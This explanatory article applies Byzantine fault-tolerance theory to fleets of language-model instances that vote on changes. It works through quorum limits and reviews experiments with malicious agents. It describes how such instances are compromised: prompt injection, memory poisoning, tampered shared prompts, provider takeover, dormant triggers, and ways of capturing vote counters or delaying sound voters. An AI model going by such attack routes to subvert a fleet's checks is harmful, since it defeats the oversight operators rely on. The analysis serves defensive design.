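# How many compromised instances a fleet of AI models can survive

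## What is a fleet of model instances, and when has it failed?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces new text in reply to the text it receives. Organisations usually run many copies of a model at once, either because one copy could not serve all the users or because they want several copies to check the same work. Each running copy, with its own context, memory and tool access, is an *instance*. A *fleet* is a set of N instances that an operator deploys for the same service or decision. Many instances now also run code, send email and change records, and engineers usually call these instances agents.

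An attacker may gain control of some of these instances. We can analyze whether the whole fleet then fails using the theory of fault tolerance, the branch of computing that studies how to build dependable systems from parts that sometimes break. The central quantity here is the *tolerance*, f, which is the largest number of compromised instances with which the fleet still meets its operator's requirement, so f is defined only once the operator has written that requirement down.

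A company might keep its customers' orders in a database. When someone proposes a change to the database, 13 instances of one model each read the proposal and vote to approve or reject it. The change goes ahead if at least seven approve. Seven is the *quorum*, q, the number of matching votes the fleet needs before it acts.

### What the instances share

The 13 instances run on the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The operator puts the same system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of everything each instance reads. All 13 can call the same tools and search the same document store, and one provider supplies the model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) classes the base model, prompt templates, tool definitions and document collections as shared dependencies, because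 a change to any of them spreads to every agent that relies on it. The paper recommends that firms keep each one under version control and review it independently.

Instances differ only in their context (the text currently in front of the model), any memory they have saved from earlier sessions, and the random choice of each word. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with identical inputs can therefore give different answers, but the random choice may add little variety. If a cleverly written proposal makes approval 99% likely in one instance, 13 separate draws will yield about 13 approvals.

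*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a context window together with the user who opened it, which is roughly one chat session. It distinguishes an instance from the "system", meaning the weights plus the software around them. On the paper's account, instances are causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as a bank account. This is weaker than statistical independence, because two instances that never interact can still make the same mistake on the same document, since the same weights process it.

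If an operator duplicates an instance mid-conversation, Chan and colleagues count the duplicate as a new instance, even though it carries the whole earlier context. So if an operator makes 13 voters by copying an instance that has already read a malicious document, all 13 have been exposed to that document before the vote begins.

### How the instances work together

Voting is supposed to let redundancy protect against error. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this on a small scale in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026). Three agents, each on a different model, read the European Chemicals Agency's page for a substance and listed its official hazard statements, and a majority vote decided which statements to keep. On substances with two or more statements, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69, the best in none of 70, and the vote in 1 of 70. The vote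 was therefore far more reliable than the weakest model but no better than the best one, though the exact figures deserve caution because the test included only nine substances.

The same study notes that the software that counts the votes, which people tend to forget, can also fail. If it fails 5% of the time, the group fails at least that often, no matter how many voters there are. Adding voters also can't correct an error that all of them received from an earlier stage.

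A second arrangement uses instances as interchangeable workers. A load balancer, a program that distributes incoming requests, sends each one to a single instance, and no other instance checks the answer. Anthropic serves Claude this way across three kinds of hardware. In August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers with the wrong configuration. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. But roughly 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted, because someone who sends many requests has many chances to reach one of the wrong servers. The cause was a bug, but the arithmetic would be similar for an attack on part of a worker pool.

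In the remaining arrangement, the instances exchange messages. One may plan a task, others may carry out parts of it, and another may assemble the results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that interact directly or by modifying an environment they share. A compromise can spread through either kind of interaction. Real deployments mix the arrangements. If the 13 database reviewers discuss a proposal before voting, they are both a voting fleet and a messaging one, and an attacker who controls one reviewer can try to persuade the other 12.

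### How an attacker gets in

A *compromised instance* is one whose outputs or actions serve an attacker, however the attack happened. *MAS-Shield* (2025), a proposed defence for groups of agents, assumes that an attacker can coordinate the compromised agents over time and make them behave arbitrarily, while the remaining agents follow the rules but may make honest errors. Most designers of voting schemes start from a milder assumption. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting among language model agents to reach business-grade reliability, treats their errors as incorrect but not adversarial. That assumption suits accidental errors, which are not coordinated, but an attacker will coordinate the compromised instances so that their votes agree.

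The best-known route is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. In the database example, the text might be in a comment on a proposed change. The attack works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in their context (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

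The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same diagnosis in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model has no such separation. The agency prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the agency's warning that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

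An injection that affects one conversation ordinarily ends with it. Memory poisoning lasts longer, because the attacker gets an instruction or a false fact into the notes that an assistant saves for later sessions. In *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers reported that over 60 days they found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make people's assistants remember a firm as a trusted source. Most were hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The researchers counted attempts, and Microsoft notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Each successful attempt would have altered only one user's assistant.

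An attacker can also compromise instances through something they share. On 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, the bot then brought up "white genocide" in reply to innocuous questions from users. xAI called the change unauthorized. Because the instances shared the prompt, a single edit was enough to affect many conversations.

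Compromise can spread even more widely through the model provider. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing large groups of agents, explicitly assumes that model providers are honest. It acknowledges that a compromised provider could take over every agent on the affected model at once. If the agents meant to check one another all run on that model, the correlation between them approaches 1 and the checks lose their value. To address this, the design uses models from several providers.

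*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) sorts such routes by where the attacker's instruction is: in the weights, in memory or a document store, in a plug-in or configuration file, or only in the text the model is currently processing. The location gives only a first guess at how many instances an attack can reach. A prompt injection on a web page that one instance visits reaches only that instance, but the same injection in the proposed database change reaches all 13, because they must all read the proposal to vote on it.

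Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that an attacker can plant an instruction weeks before it takes effect. A fleet may therefore look sound one day and have several compromised members the next, without a new break-in. Matsuoka examines an extreme version, in which a dormant instruction spreads across a population of agents and a single trigger makes them all destructive at once. He found no public record of the complete sequence up to early August 2026, though researchers have demonstrated the separate steps.

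### What counts as failure

A *failure criterion* is the stated condition under which the whole fleet counts as failed. Three criteria cover most cases, and all three may apply to the same fleet.

Under the **any-one criterion**, a single compromised instance is enough for the fleet to fail, so the tolerance is zero. This criterion applies to secrets. If each of the 13 reviewers can read the database password, the password is only as safe as the least safe reviewer. It also applies to irreversible actions that an instance can take alone. Syed and colleagues observe that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but the same error by an agent with access to a bank account or a clinic's systems may have effects that are hard to undo.

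Under the **quorum criterion**, the fleet fails when compromised instances have enough votes to decide the outcome on their own. For the 13 reviewers, that takes seven compromised instances, so the tolerance is six. This assumes that every sound reviewer rejects the malicious change. If one of them approves it by mistake, six compromised instances are enough to pass it.

Permissions determine which of these two criteria applies to a given harm. An agent without write access cannot delete protected data on its own, as Matsuoka notes. If the company takes write access away from the 13 reviewers and gives it to a small program that acts only with seven approvals, destroying the database falls under the quorum criterion instead of the any-one criterion. No similar change protects the password while every reviewer can read it.

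Under the **capacity criterion**, the fleet fails when too few sound instances remain to do its job. This can happen without an attacker. In *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), Anthropic describes how mismatched settings led its load balancer to overload some of its servers, causing about two hours of errors and degraded service across two incidents. An attacker can aim for the same result by making compromised instances refuse everything. If seven of the 13 reviewers always vote to reject, they will block every legitimate change because the other six cannot reach the quorum. An operator who shuts down each suspect instance also uses up the fleet's spare capacity.

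A stricter quorum makes capture harder and paralysis easier. If the company requires ten approvals instead of seven, an attacker needs ten instances to force a change through but only four to block all changes.

### The odds for 13 voters

Suppose that each instance has a 2% chance of compromise during some period, and that the 13 chances are independent, so that the fate of one instance tells an observer nothing about the others. The 2% is an illustration and not a measurement. The chance that all 13 stay sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 13 times, or about 77%. At least one therefore falls with probability

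1 − 0.98^13 ≈ 0.23.

For the quorum criterion the sum runs over every way in which seven or more of the 13 can fall:

P(7 or more) = Σ C(13, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(13−k), for k from 7 to 13.

C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose k instances out of 13. The k = 7 term contributes nearly all of the total. There are 1,716 possible groups of seven, and the probability that all seven instances in any particular group are compromised is about one in a trillion. The total is about 2 in a billion. The same calculation for smaller fleets shows how the two criteria diverge as the fleet grows.

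| Instances | At least one compromised | A majority compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.2 in a thousand |
| 7 | 13% | 5 in a million |
| 13 | 23% | 2 in a billion |

Whether a larger fleet is safer depends on the harm in question. Under the any-one criterion, a company that goes from one reviewer to 13, each holding the password, raises the chance of a leak more than elevenfold. Under the quorum criterion, the same change cuts the risk by a factor of ten million.

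That low probability is also sensitive to small changes. If one sound reviewer makes an honest mistake, an attacker needs only six compromised instances instead of seven, and the risk rises about fiftyfold, to one in ten million. Dependence between the instances raises the risk far more. If a single shared route, such as a stolen login that lets an attacker rewrite the system prompt, has a one in a thousand chance of compromising all 13 instances at once, the probability of a captured quorum rises to about one in a thousand. That is some 500,000 times the original figure, and adding more voters that run on the same prompt would not reduce it.

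In the limiting case, where either all 13 instances are compromised or none are, the chance of capture is 2%, the same as for a single instance. The chance of a leaked password is also 2%, down from 23%, so dependence helps under the any-one criterion. For the quorum, though, the reduction from 2% to 2 in a billion depends entirely on assuming that instances fail independently. Copies of one model are unlikely to do so, since text that misleads one copy may well mislead the next.

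## How many compromised instances can a fleet tolerate in theory?

The odds for 13 voters depended on how likely each instance was to be compromised. Computer scientists who study fault tolerance usually leave such probabilities out. They assume that an attacker controls f components and look for designs that still work whichever f the attacker chooses. The components the attacker controls have *Byzantine faults*, which means they may behave arbitrarily, even telling different peers different things. How many of them a fleet can tolerate depends mainly on whether it has a vote counter that everyone can trust.

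### With a trusted counter

In the database example, the small program that holds write access can be the counter. It accepts one vote from each instance and applies the change once it has q approvals. The compromised instances must not be able to pass a bad change by themselves, so q > f. The sound instances must also be able to pass a good change when every compromised instance rejects it, so q ≤ N − f. A suitable q exists only if N − f is larger than f, which gives

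N ≥ 2f + 1.

A fleet of thirteen instances can tolerate six compromised ones with a quorum of seven (f = 6, since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1). Any other quorum lowers f. Requiring ten approvals, for example, lowers it to three, because four compromised instances can then block every change.

Castro and Liskov (1999) use the same kind of count in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, which describes a way to run copies, or replicas, of a service such as a file system on several machines. A client sends a request and waits until f + 1 replicas return the same result. If at most f replicas are faulty, at least one of the matching replies comes from a sound replica. That reply is enough to confirm the result, because sound replicas run the same operations from the same starting state and always get the same result.

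These limits apply only to votes. If the fleet must keep a secret, it still can't tolerate even one compromised instance. Castro and Liskov note that their algorithm does not prevent a faulty replica from leaking information to an attacker.

### Without a trusted counter

Now suppose there is no counter. Each reviewer keeps its own copy of the database, tells the others how it votes, and applies the change if it hears enough approvals. A compromised reviewer can tell some peers that it approves and others that it rejects, so the copies may diverge.

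*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved that a group of three processors cannot tolerate one faulty member, although computer scientists had generally assumed that it could. Suppose there are three reviewers, where A approves a change, B rejects it and C is compromised. C tells A that it approves and tells B that it rejects. A counts two approvals and applies the change, while B counts two rejections and does not.

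It doesn't help for A and B to exchange messages about what C told them. B can tell A that C voted to reject, but A cannot know whether C lied to B or B is lying about C. B has the same problem with A. Further rounds only add more claims that neither can check, and Pease and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of rounds would not be enough.

A fourth reviewer, D, solves the problem in two rounds. In round one everybody states a vote, and in round two everybody repeats what they heard. A now has three reports of C's vote, from C, B and D, and records whichever answer the majority gives. Suppose C told A and D that it approves and told B that it rejects:

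| Recorded by | C's own message | Reports from the other two | Recorded vote for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | approve | B: reject, D: approve | approve |
| B | reject | A: approve, D: approve | approve |
| D | approve | A: approve, B: reject | approve |

The sound reviewers now have the same tally. They can record either vote for C, as long as they all record the same one. C also can't change how they record a sound reviewer's vote. For example, A receives three reports about B's vote, and the true reports from B and D outnumber C's.

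For larger groups, Pease and colleagues show that agreement is possible if and only if

N ≥ 3f + 1,

and their procedure takes f + 1 rounds. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, give the same limit in the form that made it famous: generals who communicate by messenger can agree on a plan only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal.

The impossibility proof for larger groups extends the case of A, B and C. Twelve reviewers divide into three groups of four, and each group takes the role of A, B or C. If all four members of one group are compromised, the other eight reviewers face the same problem as A and B. So 12 reviewers cannot tolerate four compromised ones, but 13 can, because 13 = 3 × 4 + 1. With 13 reviewers and no trusted counter, f falls from six to four, and the reviewers need five rounds of messages to agree.

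### Signatures and slow replies

Digital signatures help because they prevent an instance from altering a message it passes on. If C signs an approval for A and a rejection for B, A and B can show each other the signed messages and both discard C's vote. Pease and colleagues show that with signatures the sound members can agree on a common tally however many others are faulty. But a common tally can still produce the wrong decision, because seven compromised reviewers out of 13 would win the vote. Pease and colleagues therefore also give a practical limit of 2f + 1 members to tolerate f compromised ones, so the 13 reviewers can again tolerate six.

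That improvement depends on knowing when to stop waiting for a message. Castro and Liskov also use signatures, but they assume a network like the internet, where messages may arrive late or out of order, so nobody can tell whether a silent replica is faulty or just slow. They therefore need 3f + 1 replicas again. The fleet must be able to decide after hearing from N − f members, since the other f may never answer. But the silent members may all be sound, in which case f of the members that did answer are faulty. The N − 2f sound answers must outnumber the f faulty ones, so N > 3f. With 13 reviewers and f = 4, the fleet decides after nine answers, at least five of which are sound. With f = 5, it decides after eight, and as few as three may be sound.

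An operator could impose a deadline and treat every late reviewer as faulty. Castro and Liskov call this dangerous because an attacker can delay non-faulty machines until the others exclude them, which is generally easier than taking them over. The danger seems greater for language models, whose normal response times vary from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds.

### The quorum-intersection argument

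Examining the overlap between two quorums is another way to derive 3f + 1 and the quickest way to check a particular design. Suppose the fleet has no trusted counter and an attacker wants some members to accept one decision and the rest to accept a conflicting one.

1. Each decision needs q votes, so the two together need 2q. Only N instances exist, so at least 2q − N of them must have voted for both.
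2. A sound instance votes only once. Every instance in the overlap must therefore be compromised for the attack to work.
3. If the overlap is larger than f, it contains at least one sound instance, and the attack fails. The fleet is safe from conflicting decisions when 2q − N > f.
4. The fleet must still be able to decide when all f compromised instances stay silent, so q ≤ N − f.
5. Step 3 requires q to be more than (N + f)/2, and step 4 requires it to be at most N − f. Both are possible only if N > 3f.

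For 13 instances and f = 4, the quorum must be more than 8.5 and at most nine, so it is nine. Two quorums of nine share at least five members, so at least one shared member is sound. If the company chose eight instead, two quorums could share only three members, all of them compromised. With f = 5, the quorum would have to be at least ten, but only eight sound instances would remain.

A trusted counter makes steps 1 to 3 unnecessary because it keeps a single tally and rejects a second vote from the same instance. This explains the whole difference between the two limits.

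| Instances | f with a trusted counter | f without one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 16 | 7 | 5 |

The number of compromised instances a fleet can tolerate rises in steps, so adding one instance often doesn't increase it. Castro and Liskov advise against running more than 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, since the extra replicas slow the system without making it more resilient.

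### The counter becomes a target

The better figure, f = 6, holds only while nobody compromises the counter. An attacker who controls the counter can make it report seven approvals that no reviewer gave, without compromising any instances. With a 2% chance of compromise per instance, the probability of an attacker capturing a quorum was about two in a billion. Even a one in a million chance of the counter being compromised would be 500 times higher.

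The counter should therefore be simple, ordinary software that reads votes in a fixed format and checks who sent them. *The Six Sigma Agent* uses a more elaborate judge, which groups answers with similar meanings so that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as the same vote. A language model then picks the best answer from the largest group. But the model reads text that the voters wrote, so a compromised voter whose answer is in that group could include a prompt injection. The model can choose only from that group, which limits the damage, although two payment orders that name different accounts might still be similar enough to be grouped together.

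The company could also build the counter into the database server, which would check for seven signed approvals before it applied a change. An attacker who controls the server can already alter the data, so they gain little from also controlling the vote. Or the company could run four copies of the counter and tolerate one compromised copy under the 3f + 1 rule. This makes the system more complex, but the counters are conventional programs, which the classical results were meant for.

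### What changes when the voters are language models

Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic, meaning the same operation in the same state always gives the same result. Language models don't meet this requirement, which causes two separate problems.

Sound instances may word the same answer differently. Software can easily compare the votes if the 13 reviewers only say yes or no to a fixed proposal, but comparing their answers is harder when each instance writes the change itself. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) give the example of two models that write files granting the same access to a cloud storage folder, but list the settings in a different order. A counter that compares the raw text treats these as different proposals. If 12 sound instances split evenly between the two wordings, neither gets the seven votes it needs, even though all 12 agree.

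Software can convert files to a standard form before comparing them, but it may then merge proposals that differ. In He and Yu's example, one reviewer reads a wildcard in an access rule as covering every subfolder, and another reads it more narrowly. If the counter treats their approvals as votes for the same thing, it may record a quorum for a permission that most reviewers never meant to grant.

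A sound instance can also sincerely approve something wrong. In the classical theory, a component that isn't faulty gives the right answer by definition, which is why a single sound reply among f + 1 was enough. He and Yu describe a request to give a service account write access to a live system that it could previously only read. Every reviewer receives the same evidence, follows the voting rules, signs one vote and answers on time. A quorum approves, and the change breaks a security boundary the system was supposed to maintain. They call this the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that the voters followed the rules.

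They also prove that counting votes alone can never rule out approving a bad change. Any set of votes that the counter accepts could come from reviewers who correctly approved a good change or from reviewers fooled by a bad one, and a counter that uses only votes must treat the two cases alike. To guarantee anything about correctness, the operator needs something more, such as an automatic test, a trusted checker, or a limit on how many sound instances will make the same mistake.

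### Allowing for mistaken and missing votes

He and Yu develop the last of these options with two extra numbers, e and u. With high probability, no more than e uncompromised instances approve the same bad change, and no more than u uncompromised instances fail to give a usable approval to a good change, whether because they reject it, abstain, time out or word their approval in a way the counter cannot match. An instance that approves bad changes and rejects good ones can count towards both limits.

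The quorum then has to satisfy three conditions, each with a short proof.

**No bad change passes if q > f + e.** A bad change can get at most f approvals from compromised instances and e from mistaken ones, which is fewer than the q it needs.

**Two conflicting decisions cannot both pass if 2q − N > f**, by the same overlap argument as before. The condition doesn't include mistaken instances, because an instance that is wrong but follows the rules still votes only once.

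**A good change can pass if q ≤ N − f − u.** Even if the f compromised instances withhold their votes and u others are unusable, N − f − u approvals remain.

Suppose that up to two of the 13 reviewers are compromised (f = 2), up to five others may approve the same bad change (e = 5), and up to three uncompromised reviewers may be unusable for a good change (u = 3). Blocking bad changes requires a quorum q above 2 + 5 = 7, preventing conflicting decisions requires q above (13 + 2)/2 = 7.5, and letting good changes through requires q to be at most 13 − 2 − 3 = 8. Only q = 8 meets all three conditions.

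This design cannot tolerate any more faults. If e rises to six, the quorum must be at least nine, because at q = 8 two compromised and six mistaken reviewers could pass a bad change. But a good change is guaranteed only eight usable approvals, since two compromised reviewers could stay silent and three other votes could be unusable. One more unusable vote or one more compromised instance would also break the design.

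A workable whole-number quorum exists when N is greater than both 2f + e + u and 3f + 2u. With no mistaken or unusable votes, these conditions reduce to the classical N > 2f and N > 3f, and the second sets the limit because it is stricter. A fleet with a trusted counter needs to meet only the first condition, because it cannot reach conflicting decisions. The table gives the largest f that 13 instances can tolerate for illustrative values of e and u.

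| Wrong approvals (e) | Unusable votes (u) | f with a trusted counter | f without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | no workable quorum | no workable quorum |

Ordinary mistakes can use up a fleet's tolerance before any instance is compromised. They can also eliminate the extra tolerance from the trusted counter, which is two compromised instances when the reviewers are perfect and zero when e = 5 and u = 3. A high e is quite plausible for copies of one model because they may all make the same mistake, and adding more copies does not remove that risk.

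He and Yu illustrate this with two hypothetical committees of seven, each with one compromised member. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2, so all seven would have to approve, but only four approvals are guaranteed. For a committee drawn from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. The figures are invented, so they show how the calculation works but are not evidence that mixing models lowers e by that much.

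A more cautious designer could treat every mistaken instance as fully compromised and apply the old rule to the total. For f = 2 and e = 5, that would require 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 instances instead of 13. He and Yu consider this needlessly pessimistic because a mistaken instance doesn't vote twice, and the rule still doesn't allow for unusable votes.

The guarantee is also weaker than the classical one because the limits e and u hold only with a stated probability. In the seven-member example, He and Yu allow each limit to fail 5% of the time, so there is at least a 90% chance that both hold. A company that applies thousands of database changes would want a much lower failure rate, and it would have to measure e and u on its own workload, which is hard.

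### Are model errors like crashes?

Some designers avoid the stricter limit by treating model errors as *crash faults*, in which a component stops working. Established protocols for crash faults need only 2f + 1 machines. *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the agent-software company Lyzr, uses the same figure for language models on the grounds that their errors are neither hostile nor coordinated.

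The analogy is poor because a crashed instance casts no vote, while a mistaken one votes for the wrong answer. If every answer that reached a trusted counter were certain to be correct, f + 1 instances would be enough, since at least one would survive. The figure of 2f + 1 is still right for this design because its judge acts as a trusted counter, which makes 2f + 1 instances enough even against hostile voters. The result depends on the judge, and the crash assumption adds nothing and draws attention away from it.

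It also understates f. The paper assumes that agents that make a mistake are unlikely to all give the same wrong answer, and caps that probability at 1/(|Y| − 1), where |Y| is the number of possible answers. In an approve-or-reject vote, |Y| is 2, so the cap is 1 and has no effect. Mistaken reviewers all vote the same way because there is only one wrong answer.

The reliability figures also assume that agents err independently. If 13 agents each err independently 5% of the time, a majority errs about once in a million votes, within the paper's target of 3.4 per million. But the paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Its formula for correlated errors adds the correlation times the individual error rate, which is 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million votes.

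The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. It appears to make an algebraic error, giving the share of cases where errors must be independent instead of the share where they may coincide. Solved correctly for 13 agents, the formula allows a correlation of only about 0.00005, so the crash-fault shortcut fails here even without an attacker.

### What if nobody knows f?

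Chu objects more broadly that classical results assume a fixed, known number of Byzantine members whose behaviour is deterministic and verifiable. In a deployed fleet, that number can change as a compromise spreads or a poisoned component takes effect, and he concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language model agents.

Pease and colleagues assume only that no more than a certain number of processors are faulty, and that nobody knows which. Castro and Liskov likewise define f as a maximum. The actual number can change during a vote, provided that no more than f different instances are compromised over the course of that vote. The overlap argument requires each sound instance to vote once, which the software around the model can enforce, so the models don't have to be deterministic.

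The objection does hold for the choice of f. The theorems don't show how to choose f, and they guarantee nothing once the attacker compromises more than f instances. With 13 instances, a quorum of nine and no trusted counter, a fifth compromised instance can fill the whole overlap between two quorums, and this may not trigger an alarm. The objection also holds for the choice of e. He and Yu acknowledge that an attacker who picks proposals after studying the fleet, or who uses prompt injection to make sound instances approve them, can push wrong approvals past a limit measured on routine work. They recommend that the designer either set e for the worst input the attacker could choose or count the affected instances in f.

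Castro and Liskov could defend a small f because they assumed that replicas fail independently. They wrote that for this to hold under attack, each replica should run different implementations of the service code and operating system, and have a different root password and administrator. Thirteen instances of one model share their weights, their provider and usually their administrator, so an attacker who finds a way into one of them may be able to compromise more than four or six.

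## How many do fleets of language models tolerate in experiments?

Several research groups have measured tolerance directly by building a small fleet, making a set number of its members malicious, and recording how often the fleet still gets the right answer. The number of malicious members tolerated ranges from none to six out of seven. Most of this variation comes from the task and from what the malicious members do.

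### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, ran groups of seven agents, with one to six malicious agents in each. The agents answered ten school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test set and ten questions from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Agents could read their neighbours' answers and revise their own over several rounds.

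When six agents were malicious and every agent could message every other, the group correctly answered nine of the ten arithmetic problems and eight of the ten XSTest questions. The share of individual agents with the right answer rose from 63% to 81% on arithmetic and from 27% to 74% on XSTest. The paper concludes that language model agents often exceed the classical one-third limit, under which a group of seven without a trusted counter can tolerate only two compromised members.

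But the six malicious agents ran an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and were not trying to do any harm. They had the same prompts as the sound agent, which ran GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose questions that the weaker model tends to get wrong, yet it often got them right. Of the 70 initial arithmetic answers, 44 were correct, and at most ten of those came from the sound agent. The malicious agents therefore gave at least 34 right answers out of 60, so a plain majority vote would have done fairly well in such a group.

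The paper also compares these agents with "traditional" ones, which succeeded when two of the seven were malicious, or three if every agent could message every other, but failed with more. The researchers supplied the traditional agents' answers directly, and the starting accuracy of five in seven with two malicious members suggests that those members were always wrong. The two kinds of agent therefore faced very different opponents. Ten questions are also too few to measure the success rate precisely, since nine right out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

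### Why this does not contradict the theorem

The classical proof concerns members who each start with a private value, such as a vote, that the others cannot work out. But an arithmetic problem contains everything needed to answer it, so an agent that hears a wrong total can add up the numbers itself. Sound agents that can all solve the problem will agree without exchanging messages.

If the counter in the database example could check every answer perfectly, one sound reviewer out of 13 would be enough, because the counter would discard wrong answers however many votes they had. The tolerance would be 12, but it would come from the checking rather than the voting. This is consistent with He and Yu's proof, which rules out guarantees of correctness only for counters that use votes alone.

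The experiment also measured something different from what the theorem covers. Classical agreement requires only that the sound members agree with each other, so when six of seven members are malicious, the one sound member satisfies it automatically. The accuracy figures average over all seven agents, so they mostly show whether the malicious agents changed their answers, which instances really controlled by an attacker would have no reason to do.

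### When there is no answer to check

If checking explains the high tolerance, that tolerance should disappear on tasks where agents can't check. The fleet would then have to rely on counting votes, and at best it could tolerate as many compromised agents as the limits in the previous section allow. Real reviews include both kinds of task. The 13 reviewers can check whether a database change adds up a column correctly, but not whether a manager approved a contractor's access if the only evidence is a comment inside the proposal.

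*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses a task with no right answer. Each sound agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and no agent has any reason to prefer one number over another. To succeed, the sound agents must all settle on the same number, and one of them must have started with it. In each round they broadcast a number and a short justification, then vote on whether to stop. The run ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, and it fails if that hasn't happened after 50 rounds.

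Even without an attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Agents on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, and agents on the even smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of 16 succeeded less often than groups of four (33.3% against 46.6%). Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that malicious members might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

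The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight sound ones, all running on Qwen3-14B. A single malicious agent was enough to make agreement collapse. The sound agents usually failed because they ran out of time, and rarely because they settled on a bad number.

A classical protocol would have tolerated one malicious member out of nine, two out of ten or three out of 11. The attackers here were also weaker than Byzantine ones, because they had to send the same message to everybody. They couldn't block the vote to stop either, since eight sound agents make up more than two-thirds of even the largest group. The sound agents still failed to converge. A real fleet that did this would fail the capacity criterion, because it would make no decision. The result suggests that designers shouldn't ask models to reach agreement by discussion. Instead, each model can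 supply one vote, and ordinary software can run the protocol or count the votes.

### Weighting votes by confidence

Zheng and colleagues used their first results to design a voting rule that gives confident agents more influence. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

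They measured confidence in two ways, one of which was to ask the model. When they did this with six GPT-3.5-turbo agents out of seven, all able to message one another, the rule raised individual accuracy from 70% to 90% on arithmetic, but only from 26% to 30% on XSTest, where the questions call for judgement rather than calculation.

The other method was to train a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to predict whether the answer is right. Here the sound agent ran Llama 3.1 8B and the six malicious ones ran its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. Accuracy started at 14%, or one agent in seven, which means the malicious agents got every question wrong. It ended at 100% on both tasks.

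This is a fairer test of the rule because the malicious agents actually started out wrong. But the researchers again chose ten questions per task to separate the two models, and the classifier was right only about 85% of the time on a larger set of arithmetic answers. An operator who hosts the models can read an instance's activations even after it has followed a prompt injection, which makes them harder to fake than a stated confidence. But the classifier had learned from ordinary mistakes, and the researchers did not test whether it would detect such an instance.

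### Where the malicious agents sit

The same study placed malicious agents at critical points in the network, such as the hub of a star, the root of a tree or the best-connected nodes. The results for the star, at least on XSTest, contradict Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that the agents remained robust. Without confidence weighting, the group got nine of ten questions right when the hub was sound and all six outer agents were malicious, but only one right when the hub was malicious.

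The pattern is clearer with confidence weighting based on activations. In a star with a sound hub, all seven agents finished with the right answer. Three did in a chain, and two did in a star with a malicious hub. We would expect these numbers if the sound agent convinced only its direct neighbours. In groups of 15 with 14 malicious members, the chain and the star with a malicious hub each ended with two agents right.

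The paper nevertheless counts the group's answer as correct in all of these layouts. The last step picks the most confident answer from all the agents, so it acts as a trusted counter that receives each agent's answer directly. An agent's position therefore matters much less. If the 13 database reviewers send their votes straight to the counter, no reviewer can come between another and the decision, whereas a lead reviewer who receives all the comments and writes the summary is in the same position as the hub of a star.

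Some designs appoint a leader, and the other agents vote on its proposal. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, simulated two such designs and found that the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of malicious leaders in a row. A leaderless design took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of malicious agents.

### One agent that lies about its confidence

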